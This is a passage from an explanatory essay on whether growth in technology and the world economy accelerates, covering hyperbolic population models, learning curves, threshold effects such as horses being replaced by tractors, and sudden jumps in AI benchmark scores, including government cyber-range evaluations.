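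Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that combined learning and the passage of time. It fitted past data well but forecast badly, so they could not use the records to separate the two causes. A formula based on yearly production alone did worse over short periods but not much worse overall, which suggests that some of the savings came from the size of the factories rather than from learning.

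Nagy and colleagues found that brewing and offshore gas pipelines, like computers, improved roughly exponentially, though more slowly. Beer isn't used to design better breweries, but brewers can buy better pumps, instruments and refrigerators from other industries, and they can sell more beer. So a steady exponential fall in a product's cost doesn't show that the product helps to improve itself.

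### A century of records in computing

If feedback were strong enough to shorten each doubling, the effect should appear in long records of computing. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examines six such records, covering data storage, data transmission and computing speed, along with the cost of each. Five go back to the nineteenth century. The paper includes only machines that improved on every earlier one.

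A formula that allows slower-than-exponential, exponential, or hyperbolic growth gave a hyperbolic fit for all six series, with doubling times that shrank over the decades. A plain exponential fitted significantly worse in every case. The dates at which the fitted hyperbolas reach infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful.

The result is consistent with the 2013 study, because a curve that bends gently over a hundred years looks straight over twenty or thirty. It is good evidence that computing improved faster in the late twentieth century than in the early twentieth century, but much weaker evidence that the improvement accelerated continuously. Nagy and colleagues also fitted two exponentials joined at a single break, which matched the data better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. Kurzweil's double exponential did worse than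 the hyperbola in four of the six. The differences were too small to choose between the three, and Nagy and colleagues warn that curves fitted to past data in this way are unreliable guides to the future.

The economist William Nordhaus, using separate measurements of computing speed, concluded that the pace of improvement changed sharply around the Second World War. Unlike a steady acceleration, a single change could reflect the move from mechanical to electronic machines, and it would give no reason to expect another.

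None of the six series includes research effort, so we can't tell from them how much of the speed-up came from better tools. In Jones's equation with r constant, a technology's steady growth rate is r times the growth rate of research. If research begins to grow at 6 per cent a year instead of 3, the technology's doubling time eventually halves, even if tools help no more than before. Computing grew from a few inventors of calculating machines to a worldwide industry during this period, and a growing workforce could explain at least some of the acceleration.

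### Chip-design software

Kurzweil's workstations ran chip-design software, which is the most direct case of computers helping to make better computers. The investor's essay *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) gives the software that controls manufacturing as another example, and describes each record-breaking computer as an attempt to build the best machine "with the tools of the day".

These tools were almost certainly necessary, since nobody lays out circuits the size of those made in 2014 by hand. The number of transistors per square millimetre rose about three million times as much that year as in 1971, with 18 times the research effort, so the gain per researcher was about 165,000 times as large.

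But the absolute count overstates how much the tools helped. Shrinking every transistor by 30 per cent in each direction doubles the density whatever their original size, so an equally good idea adds more transistors per square millimetre when it comes later. The percentage gain is therefore a better measure of what researchers achieved, and by that measure each of them achieved about an eighteenth as much at the end of those four decades as at the start. The software improved enormously over that time, but not enough to make up for the growing difficulty of the problems.

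A fair test of the software alone would give similar teams the same chip to design, some with old tools and some with new, and compare the hours they took. The industry-wide figures can't isolate the software's effect because they show only the combined effect of better tools, harder problems and more people. Even faster design wouldn't be enough to show that better tools speed up the making of better tools, because the chips also have to be manufactured. Nagy and colleagues quote an estimate from 2004 that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years.

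*Transcending Moore's Law* concludes, on weak evidence, that the pace of innovation doesn't depend on the economy. If that were right, the 18-fold rise in research might have been unnecessary. The essay's long chart of computing power runs smoothly through the Great Depression and two world wars, but a few slow years would barely show on its logarithmic axis, which covers many powers of ten. The chart also leaves out research spending, which may have held up better than the economy did.

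### When a new method replaces an old one

Kurzweil argued that diminishing returns apply to one method at a time, and that another method then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. The computing records give this some support. Nagy and colleagues' data on computing speed run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and their data on storage run from punched cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks. In both cases, progress continued after individual methods reached their limits. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for computing, says the industry had kept doubling for a century by "inventing its way around each successive barrier".

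A chain of S-curves produces exponential growth only if the replacements arrive on schedule and each offers as large a multiple as the last, and nothing about an S-curve guarantees either. Suppose each method improves performance a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, before it runs out. If a new method takes over every twenty years, performance doubles every two years on average. If the next replacement takes forty years to arrive, the average doubling time over that stretch is four years. Kurzweil's chart of computing contains five methods and so only four replacements, all in a field that people chose to study because it had kept improving. A series of record performances also leaves out would-be replacements that never beat the older technology.

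Even deciding where one method ends can be difficult. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes technological progress as a series of S-shaped phases, and what Kurzweil counts as one method can contain smaller phases. The paper also notes that the doubling time for components on a chip lengthened from one year to 18 months and then two years. Anyone who chooses the boundaries afterwards can fit a chain of S-curves to almost any rising line.

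New methods don't remove the need for more effort. The 18-fold increase in chip research happened entirely within the era of integrated circuits, and it only kept the rate of improvement constant. *What Next?* reports that computing's scientific literature was doubling every five years while the technology doubled every 18 months. If papers are a rough guide to effort, this gives an r of about 3, close to the figure for chips. The industry did find ways around its barriers, but it needed many more inventors each time.

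A new method sometimes brings a sudden gain. Erdil and colleagues tracked the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024, measuring how much less computing it needed to play equally well. The savings grew in small steps until 2020, then jumped when the developers added neural networks. Researchers outside computer chess had done most of the work behind that method, so counting the people improving Stockfish would have given little warning of the jump.

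Coal power stopped getting cheaper years before solar, its likely successor, was ready to undercut it. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues put the wholesale cost of coal power at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and did not expect it to fall. Solar power was getting cheaper quickly, but they still forecast a cost of 6 cents for a home system in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, excluding storage.

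## Has growth sped up over human history?

Growth has sped up over the long run. The human population took roughly 2,500 years to double in early farming times and less than 40 years in the second half of the twentieth century. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, as Roodman reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). If growth had been purely exponential, the doubling time would have stayed the same throughout. Researchers disagree about whether growth sped up continuously, as a feedback loop could cause it to, or in a few separate jumps, and about whether it has stopped speeding up.

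### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They started from the usual reasoning in biology: animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, so growth slows as numbers rise and the population follows an S-curve. But people can communicate. They can form coalitions, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may protect and feed its members better. So the growth rate might rise with the population N:

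dN/dt = a · N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is

N = K / (T − t)^k

where t is the date, T is the date at which N becomes infinite, and a, k and K are constants. The best fit had k = 0.99, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and T = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. With k so close to 1, this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola C/(T − t), and the feedback exponent p is about 2.

The paper's full title gives the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. The fit did point to mid-November, but with a margin of 5.5 years the exact day meant nothing. The physicist Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the date was also von Foerster's birthday. But the paper had a serious purpose, because von Foerster and colleagues wanted governments to hold population steady with a "peoplo-stat". This would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children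 per family.

The table compares the formula with later estimates, from the economic historian DeLong (1998) up to 1998 and from Yakovenko for 2023.

| Year | Estimated population | Doubling time since the previous date | Doomsday formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | | |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 2,500 years | |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 570 years | 95 million |
| 1000 | 265 million | 1,600 years | 190 million |
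| 1500 | 425 million | 730 years | 360 million |
| 1750 | 720 million | 330 years | 680 million |
| 1850 | 1.2 billion | 140 years | 1.1 billion |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | 94 years | 2.4 billion |
| 1998 | 6 billion | 38 years | 6.5 billion |
| 2023 | 8.06 billion | 59 years | 54 billion |

If population has grown by about 1 per cent a year since 2023, it stood at roughly 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026.

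The formula predicted world population well for almost forty years after publication, even though the population's growth rate peaked in 1968. The population grew by 2.1 per cent that year, faster than the 1.7 per cent the formula implies. This put the actual population slightly ahead of the formula's prediction, and the gap took decades to close.

The good fit is weaker evidence that a single process ran through two thousand years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years from the figures available in her day. Yakovenko's refit, using data from 10,000 BC to 2023, suggests she could not have. Its plot of 1/N follows the straight line of hyperbolic growth only after about 1700, and that line puts doomsday in 2030. The earlier data fit a curve that starts out exponential and slowly becomes hyperbolic, which puts doomsday in 3130.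 Around 1700 the yearly increase in population quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

After 2000, the data no longer follow the line. Yakovenko uses a formula from physics to replace the infinity with a smooth peak, and predicts that population will reach a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030 and then fall. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's maximum already looks too low, because growth of only 0.7 per cent a year since 2023 would have taken the population past it.

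### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues said little about how a larger population raises its own growth rate. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by combining two assumptions. The first is that any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it, so a larger population produces more ideas for everyone. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that when technology improves, people have more surviving children until income per person falls back to subsistence.

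A simple version shows why this gives a hyperbola. Let P be population and A technology, with a fixed amount of land, so that

output = A · P^α

where α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Output per person is then A · P^(α−1). If births always bring it back to the same level, P must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α = 2/3, for example, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people. Now suppose that each person adds to technology at a fixed percentage rate. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to P, and so does population, which makes dP/dt proportional to P².

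This kind of acceleration can continue even if ideas get harder to find. In Jones's research equation, with no duplicated effort, the growth rate of technology is proportional to P/A^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Since P rises as A³ in the example, growth speeds up as long as β is below 3. Roodman cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues of 3.1 for the American economy since 1930, just above that limit, but nobody can measure β for ancient farming.

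The Malthusian half of the argument agrees with the figures we have. In the estimates Roodman uses, world output per person rose only from $467 in AD 1 to $566 in 1500, while population grew two and a half times. To test the other half, Kremer compared societies isolated from one another and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster growth in technology and population. This is better evidence than a fitted curve because it compares separate histories. But there are few such societies, and the larger ones often had more land and more species to domesticate, which could also have sped up their growth.

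### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman wrote the 2020 paper at Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know whether growth might speed up again. It models the whole world's output, starting from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people at $400 a year each) and ending at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Informally, the equation is

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest and δ allows for wear and loss. B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate, and it equals p − 1, so any value above 0 gives a singularity, if the shocks allow it.

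The shocks have lasting effects. A plague, for example, shrinks the economy, which slows innovation and delays later growth. Roodman used methods from stock option pricing to calculate how likely each observed level of output was, given the previous observation. He then chose the parameter values that made the whole record most likely. The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half.

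Roodman then ran thousands of simulated histories. In one, output goes to infinity by 3000 BC, while in others it is still finite in AD 5000. Real output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In half of the simulations that start from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047, with a 95 per cent margin of 16 years either way.

Roodman takes the date as a sign that the model must fail before then. But the tendency to explode comes from reinvestment, not only from fitting a curve to data. Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Twice as many workers with twice as much equipment make twice as much, and doubled technology doubles that again, so output rises to four. Reinvesting at the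 same rate then adds four units to each input, making six, and output rises to 36, a ninefold increase after a fourfold one. Standard economic models avoid this acceleration by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates that output doesn't affect.

The model fits less well in recent centuries, where the data are best. To test it, Roodman fitted it to the data before each date and checked where the next observation fell among the model's simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the model underestimated the Industrial Revolution. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been low in the simulated range. The median date at which simulated output becomes infinite is 2031 when the model is fitted to data through 2000, and 2047 when the data extend through 2019.

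### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson fitted a different pattern to world output. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he treats history as a few long periods of ordinary exponential growth, each far faster than the last.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
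| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

On this view, a new way of living starts as a small, fast-growing sector inside the old economy. Total growth hardly changes until the new sector is large, and then the whole economy grows at the new sector's rate. Perhaps a new way of living can't start until the economy reaches some minimum size or density. The transition to farming was sharp because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The transition to industry was gradual because, as Hanson suggests, farming and industry helped each other: better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools.

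Hanson's curve missed the data by 1.7 per cent on average, against 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. This comparison makes Hanson's growth modes look better than they should, because his curve has eight adjustable numbers for 54 data points, while a hyperbola has two or three.

If the shift from industry to the next growth mode speeds up growth by as large a factor as earlier shifts did, output will double about every two weeks. Hanson thought such a transition likely within a century, but the evidence for its timing is thin. The same model gives dates of 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on what one assumes the modes have in common, and the first two had already passed when Hanson revised the paper.

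Recent growth is a problem for Hanson too. Hanson estimated that the world economy's doubling time in 2000 was about 15 years, and said it was longer than 6.3 years because the transition to industry was only half complete. If so, growth should have kept speeding up, but the next doubling took 19 years.

If growth follows a noisy hyperbola, a larger economy tends to grow faster, so acceleration should give some warning. If growth instead comes in modes, we can infer little from decades of steady growth about whether a jump is near.

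### How much do the ancient figures tell us?

To choose between these patterns, we need to know how fast populations grew thousands of years ago, but the figures are partly guesses. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book by McEvedy and Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." One database gives its population estimates a margin of error of 5 per cent for 1900, 25 per cent for 1700 and 75 per cent for AD 1.

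An error well within that margin can remove the acceleration. On DeLong's figures, population doubled every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and every 1,140 years from then until 1500. If 225 million people were alive in AD 1, a third more than DeLong's figure, the doubling times would be about 1,700 and 1,600 years, and growth would have been almost exponential for over eleven thousand years.

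Another weakness of the output estimates is that Roodman filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. In the resulting series, income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land. Roodman tested the effect of bad data by moving all the early figures down or up by their margins of error, and the median date changed only to 2050 or 2043. But moving them all in the same direction doesn't show how an error in just one would affect the date.

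The studies also don't independently confirm one another, because they share data. Kremer and Roodman both relied on McEvedy and Jones, DeLong used Kremer's series, and Hanson used DeLong's. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy, but it uses DeLong's data too.

### One curve or a few jumps?

Garfinkel concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbola. When he fitted population data up to 1700, the effect of population on its own growth rate came out between −0.2 and 0.5, where 0 means exponential growth and 1 is Kremer's prediction. Roodman replied that Kremer's exact value doesn't matter much, because any value above 0 leads to a singularity. He is right about that, but Garfinkel's range includes 0, so it doesn't rule out exponential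 growth.

Paul Christiano, who had defended the long-run acceleration against Felten, also replied. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 may be too poor to use. But he argued that even without them, growth has sped up over very long periods, and the data since 1500 show it rising over centuries. He added that a curve made of three exponentials fits those centuries badly, even though it has more adjustable numbers. Garfinkel answered that a change from farming to industry could take centuries and would therefore look gradual. He also argued that the years after 1500 were unusual because potatoes and maize from the Americas allowed populations elsewhere to grow.

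They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel pointed to many ways industrial societies differ from farming ones, including their energy sources, transport, schooling and organised research. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel thought these changes might have triggered one another. In one account he described, trade raised English wages, which together with cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines then made further research profitable.

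A continuous process can also produce what looks like a jump. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, built a growth model in which technology and population grow for thousands of years while living standards barely rise. Living standards then increase dramatically. So the sudden rise in incomes doesn't by itself show that a new process began.

Garfinkel claimed only that jumps were about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola. So the historical record is good evidence that growth rates can change enormously, but it is little help in predicting when they will next change. Christiano's own forecast from history was "maybe, maybe not", but he still considered this an important correction to the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past.

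### Charts of milestones

Kurzweil and others have also argued for acceleration by listing great events and showing that the gaps between them shrink towards the present. Roodman describes an early example, François Meyer's 1947 list of four upswings in human development, dated 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. Each gap is about 0.4 times as long as the one before. If that continued, the gaps would shrink to nothing around 2180.

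The pattern depends on which events someone chooses. If 1100 is replaced with 1450, roughly when printing with movable type began in Europe, the last two gaps become 2,000 and 300 years, and the regular pattern disappears. People also know more about recent times and divide them more finely. A list might have one entry for all of early toolmaking but separate entries for the telephone, radio, television and the Internet. Anyone who picks one event from about a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000 and so on will get steadily shrinking gaps whatever the true pace of change. Population figures are uncertain, but they measure the same thing throughout.

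Even people who accept such charts disagree about what comes next. Andrey Korotayev, who studies mathematical patterns in long-run history, thinks simple formulas describe the growth of complexity on Earth over billions of years surprisingly well. But he interprets the singularity in these formulas as the point where the pace of change begins to slow, and he sees no reason to expect the enormous acceleration that Kurzweil predicted.

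### Why the pattern broke

Kremer's loop depends on extra output leading to a larger population, which happened less and less from the 1960s. Higher income had once led to larger families, but now it was associated with smaller ones. The world's women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a cut of about that size, and it happened without the "peoplo-stat", the population control mechanism they had proposed. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

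The hyperbola would soon have stopped fitting population growth anyway. In 2000 the doomsday formula implied that population would double in about 13 years, and people can't bear and raise children that fast.

Once population growth slowed, the supply of new researchers no longer rose automatically with output. Countries made up for this by educating more people and moving a larger share of them into research. This is how American research effort could grow 20-fold after the 1930s, but the share of people working in research can't rise forever.

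This explanation fits the world as a whole better than it fits the richest countries. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, so the link between output and people was weakening there long before 1960. Yet income per person grew by a fairly steady 1.7 per cent a year throughout. Roodman notes that economists have no simple theory of why this growth was so steady, so they can't be sure whether the recent calm is permanent or temporary.

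### Could AI restore the link?

If machines could do researchers' work, higher output could again lead to more research, without people having to have more children. A richer economy could pay for more computers to run AI systems, whose ideas would raise output and so pay for still more computers. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, while a company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has a machine to run it on. This could work even if the systems were no cleverer than people, as long as they could do the same research at a reasonable cost. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

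History gives this argument only limited support. Even if Kremer was right, he was describing what happened when the number of people grew, and people can do every job in an economy, including farming, building, teaching, running experiments and having ideas. If AI systems could do only some of these jobs, the rest would still depend on human workers, and growth might stay close to its old rate.

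We also can't apply Roodman's estimate of B to AI research, because it describes an economy in which labour, skills, capital and technology all grew together over twelve thousand years. Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration depends on how quickly its problems get harder, which population figures don't measure.

Physical limits could also slow growth. New ideas take time to spread, and computers need energy and materials. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, partly because people in the model can't change their behaviour when resources run short.

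The argument that AI could speed up growth can still hold if past growth came in jumps rather than along a hyperbola going back to the Stone Age, because AI could start another jump. The blog Cold Takes has used the loop of ideas, output and people to argue that this century may be unusually important. Its post *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. The case for AI therefore has to rest mainly on what AI systems can do and how much research they can take over.

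## How can steady progress have sudden effects?

Sudden effects can come from a threshold as well as from accelerating growth. A quantity may rise or fall smoothly while people care only whether it has passed some fixed level, such as a rival's price or a human's skill. Suppose a machine does the same work as a team of horses at four times the cost, and its cost falls by 5 per cent a year. A farmer who looks only at cost keeps the horses for 27 years and replaces them in the 28th, although the machine improved at the same rate throughout.

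Farmers differ, of course. Some might pay half as much again for a machine that doesn't need feeding in winter, while others might wait until it costs half as much as the horses. The cost takes 21 years to fall from the first level to the second, so the whole market changes slowly even though each farmer switches in a day. Roughly,

time the change takes = spread of the thresholds ÷ speed of progress

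with costs measured on a logarithmic scale. A change can be quick because progress is fast or because the thresholds lie close together.

A farmer who replaces horses with machines at the break-even point gains almost nothing at first, since the two cost the same. The savings come later, as machines get cheaper, but the horses lose all their work at once. Crossing a threshold can therefore end the use of an old method quickly without a sudden gain in output.

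### Engines and horses

*Horses*, a five-minute talk that Andy Jones published in December 2025, makes the threshold argument with three examples. Jones was one of the first researchers hired at Anthropic and is not the economist behind the research equation. In the first example, engines improved by 20 per cent a decade for two centuries, doubling about every 38 years. Horses "didn't notice" for the first 120 years, but 90 per cent of those in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

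The census figures show a slower decline. The horse and mule counts below come from Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007) and match the farm census in USDA's *Horses and Mules*. The third column divides these counts by the census population.

| Year | Horses and mules | Per 100 people | Change in number over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million | 28 | |
| 1910 | 24.0 million | 26 | +2.5 million |
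| 1920 | 25.2 million | 24 | +1.2 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 15 | −6.3 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 11 | −5.0 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 5 | −6.3 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 1.7 | −4.5 million |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number of horses fell by 60 per cent. The chart in Andy Jones's essay shows horses per person, which fell faster because the human population was growing, but still by only 67 per cent. Jones also writes that 93 per cent of the 25 million horses alive in 1920 disappeared "not very long after". That figure matches the fall in horses per person from 1920 to 1960, so the decline took about four decades rather than the two he gives.

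The decline was also fairly even. The country lost between 4.5 and 6.3 million animals in each of those four decades, and the percentage losses grew mainly because fewer animals were left.

Different users of horses had different thresholds for replacing them, and towns replaced theirs first. The 1900 census, which Roberts reproduces in *Number And Value Of Horses*, counted 2.9 million horses off farms. By 1935 only about 500,000 work animals worked outside farming, according to an editorial from the magazine The Southern Planter, reprinted as *Editorial Warns of Coming Shortage of Horses and Mules, 1936* (2013).

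On farms, tractors first replaced the teams of horses and mules that pulled heavy machinery. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, found that the animals still planted 12 per cent of the land sown with corn and cotton planters in 1956, but only 2 per cent of the land sown with grain drills. A 1943 study in the South found that using a tractor instead of mules could halve the running costs of some jobs. But mules lasted longest in parts of the South, because a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco often couldn't afford a tractor and its implements. Each farm may have changed quickly, but farms' thresholds for switching varied so much that the country took forty years to switch.

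The long period before the fall was also more complicated than the essay suggests. The number of horses and mules on American farms rose almost sixfold between 1840 and 1920, and about 70 per cent of the increase came west of the Mississippi, where settlers were starting new farms. The tractor, usually with a petrol engine, finally replaced farm horses. Nobody could have used two hundred years of progress in steam engines to predict when a small, versatile tractor would become cheaper than a team of horses.

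### Chess

Chess gives an exact version of the argument. If d is a program's Elo rating minus its human opponent's, the program's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

According to Andy Jones, chess programs gained 50 points a year for forty years. The next table shows a program that improves at this rate and starts 1,000 points behind a human of constant strength.

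| Year | Program's rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 | −500 | 5% |
| 15 | −250 | 19% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 25 | +250 | 81% |
| 30 | +500 | 95% |
| 40 | +1,000 | 99.7% |

The program's rating rises by the same amount every year, but more than three-fifths of the rise in its score comes in the ten years around the point when its rating passes its opponent's. A grandmaster who played the program ten times a year would win almost every game for most of the first decade and might conclude that it wasn't improving.

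According to the essay, a grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000 and lose 90 per cent ten years later. At 50 rating points a year, that change would take about 15 years, because the program has to go from 382 points below its opponent (an expected score of 10 per cent) to 382 points above (90 per cent), a gain of about 763 points. In ten years it could go only from 19 to 81 per cent, and going from 10 to 90 per cent would require 76 points a year. The starting point is also doubtful, since IBM's Deep Blue, though a special-purpose machine, had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. But 15 years is still a short part of forty years, so the essay's main point holds.

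### Questions at Anthropic

The third example is Andy Jones's own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. In December Anthropic's AI model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80 per cent of the questions he used to get had disappeared, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) describes a chart of these figures, in which human answers decline gradually while Claude's rise sharply from October 2024.

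Most of Claude's answers didn't replace human ones. If the 80 per cent applied to the whole group, Claude took over about 3,200 questions a month. The other 27,000 or so were additional, perhaps because more people had joined, or because people ask more when they can get an immediate answer without bothering anyone.

The switch took months instead of decades partly because the thresholds were close together. The questions were similar, and a new employee could try Claude without buying anything and could still ask a colleague. A farmer had to find the money for a tractor before trying one.

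It is less clear that the underlying progress was steady. The essay gives a measure of how good the machines were for horses and chess, but for AI it gives worldwide spending on data centres, which had reached about 2 per cent of American GDP a year and was doubling regularly. Spending is an input, so Claude's ability to answer these questions could have jumped while spending rose smoothly.

Programmers noticed a similar change a year later. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Willison's weblog (2026), wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Karpathy thought the models had become much better, but a modest improvement could also feel this sudden if it crossed a threshold. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and checking an agent's attempt takes 15 minutes. If the attempt fails, the programmer still has to spend the hour, so the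 agent saves time on average only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. Raising its success rate from 20 to 30 per cent would turn an average loss of three minutes per task into a saving of three minutes, and that small change could decide whether anyone uses it.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Test scores can jump for the same reason. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems written by experts. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). When Tier 4, the most difficult part, launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 per cent, according to *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen* (2026), by henry for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98. Tier 4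 now has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), so the model solved 40 of the 41 unpublished ones.

Some of this jump could come from changes to the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so 19 of the original 50 were flawed. If models could never get credit on those 19, a score of 5 per cent on the old test would correspond to about 8 per cent on the other 31. That difference explains very little of the rise to 97.6 per cent. The errors may have done more to delay the rise, by holding scores down until they were corrected. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 a fault in the grading program had denied several versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 credit for a problem they had solved.

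A percentage score also produces an S-curve, as in chess. While the problems are much too hard for a model, even large improvements barely affect its score. But the S-curve can't explain why the rise took only 14 months. The odds of solving a problem went from 19 to 1 against to 40 to 1 in favour, a 760-fold increase. If the problems were all equally hard, that would be like gaining about 1,150 Elo points, which would take 23 years at the pace of chess programs.

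So either mathematical ability improved very fast, or the Tier 4 problems were so similar in difficulty that a smaller improvement was enough to solve nearly all of them. Probably both are true, since Epoch AI chose these problems for being exceptionally hard. A test that ranged from school arithmetic to famous unsolved problems would have shown a slower rise over the same period.

### A simulated company network

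The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks without human help. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it completed, its last run having stopped because of an unrelated technical fault.

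Zero Energy was a new test, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists only three models that tried it. Its description as "never beaten" therefore refers only to the failures of one earlier model.

The scoring also makes the difference look larger, because a break-in that fails at the last step counts the same as one that fails at the first. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and any failure ends the run. A model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time completes the attack in 3 per cent of runs (0.9^32). At 95 per cent per step it completes 19 per cent of runs, and at 99 per cent it completes 72 per cent. Real models can sometimes retry a step, so these figures only illustrate how a modest gain on each step can greatly increase the share of attacks completed.

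AISI published results for partial progress on an easier network, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times in ten. A later version of Mythos Preview finished six times in ten. The average number of steps rose substantially between the first two models, but counting only completed attacks makes the same improvement look like a jump from zero.

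Other measures suggest how much GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the two models score 166 and 162 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that they tie at 61 on a different index. General indexes could miss a gain in one field, so tests of hacking are a better comparison. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent on one set of realistic attacks. On another, it rose from 17 to 39 per cent for hard challenges, while neither model solved any in the top category. Hacking ability did improve sharply, but less than a change from failing every run to passing every run suggests.

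Even the software that connects a model to a test can make scores jump. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that one model got both scores on the same puzzle test, depending on the setup. Comparing an old model in the first setup with a new one in the second would show a jump of about 37 points even if the new model were no better.

### How many thresholds does a job have?

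Human skill varies widely, so "human level" is hard to treat as a single threshold. A beginner at a chess club might have a rating of 1,000, and the world's best players are above 2,800. A program that gains 50 points a year takes 36 years to get from the first rating to the second. It overtakes each player within about 15 years, but different players in different decades. If AI improves much faster at some task, it could cross the whole human range in a few years, and the change would be sudden for the profession as well as for each worker.

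Most jobs also combine many tasks, and AI may reach the required standard on each at a different time. Answering questions from new employees was only part of Andy Jones's work. Employers who still need a person for the remaining tasks may keep that person but change their duties, so the number of jobs can stay level while the work changes quickly. The remaining tasks can also limit overall progress, as the next section discusses.

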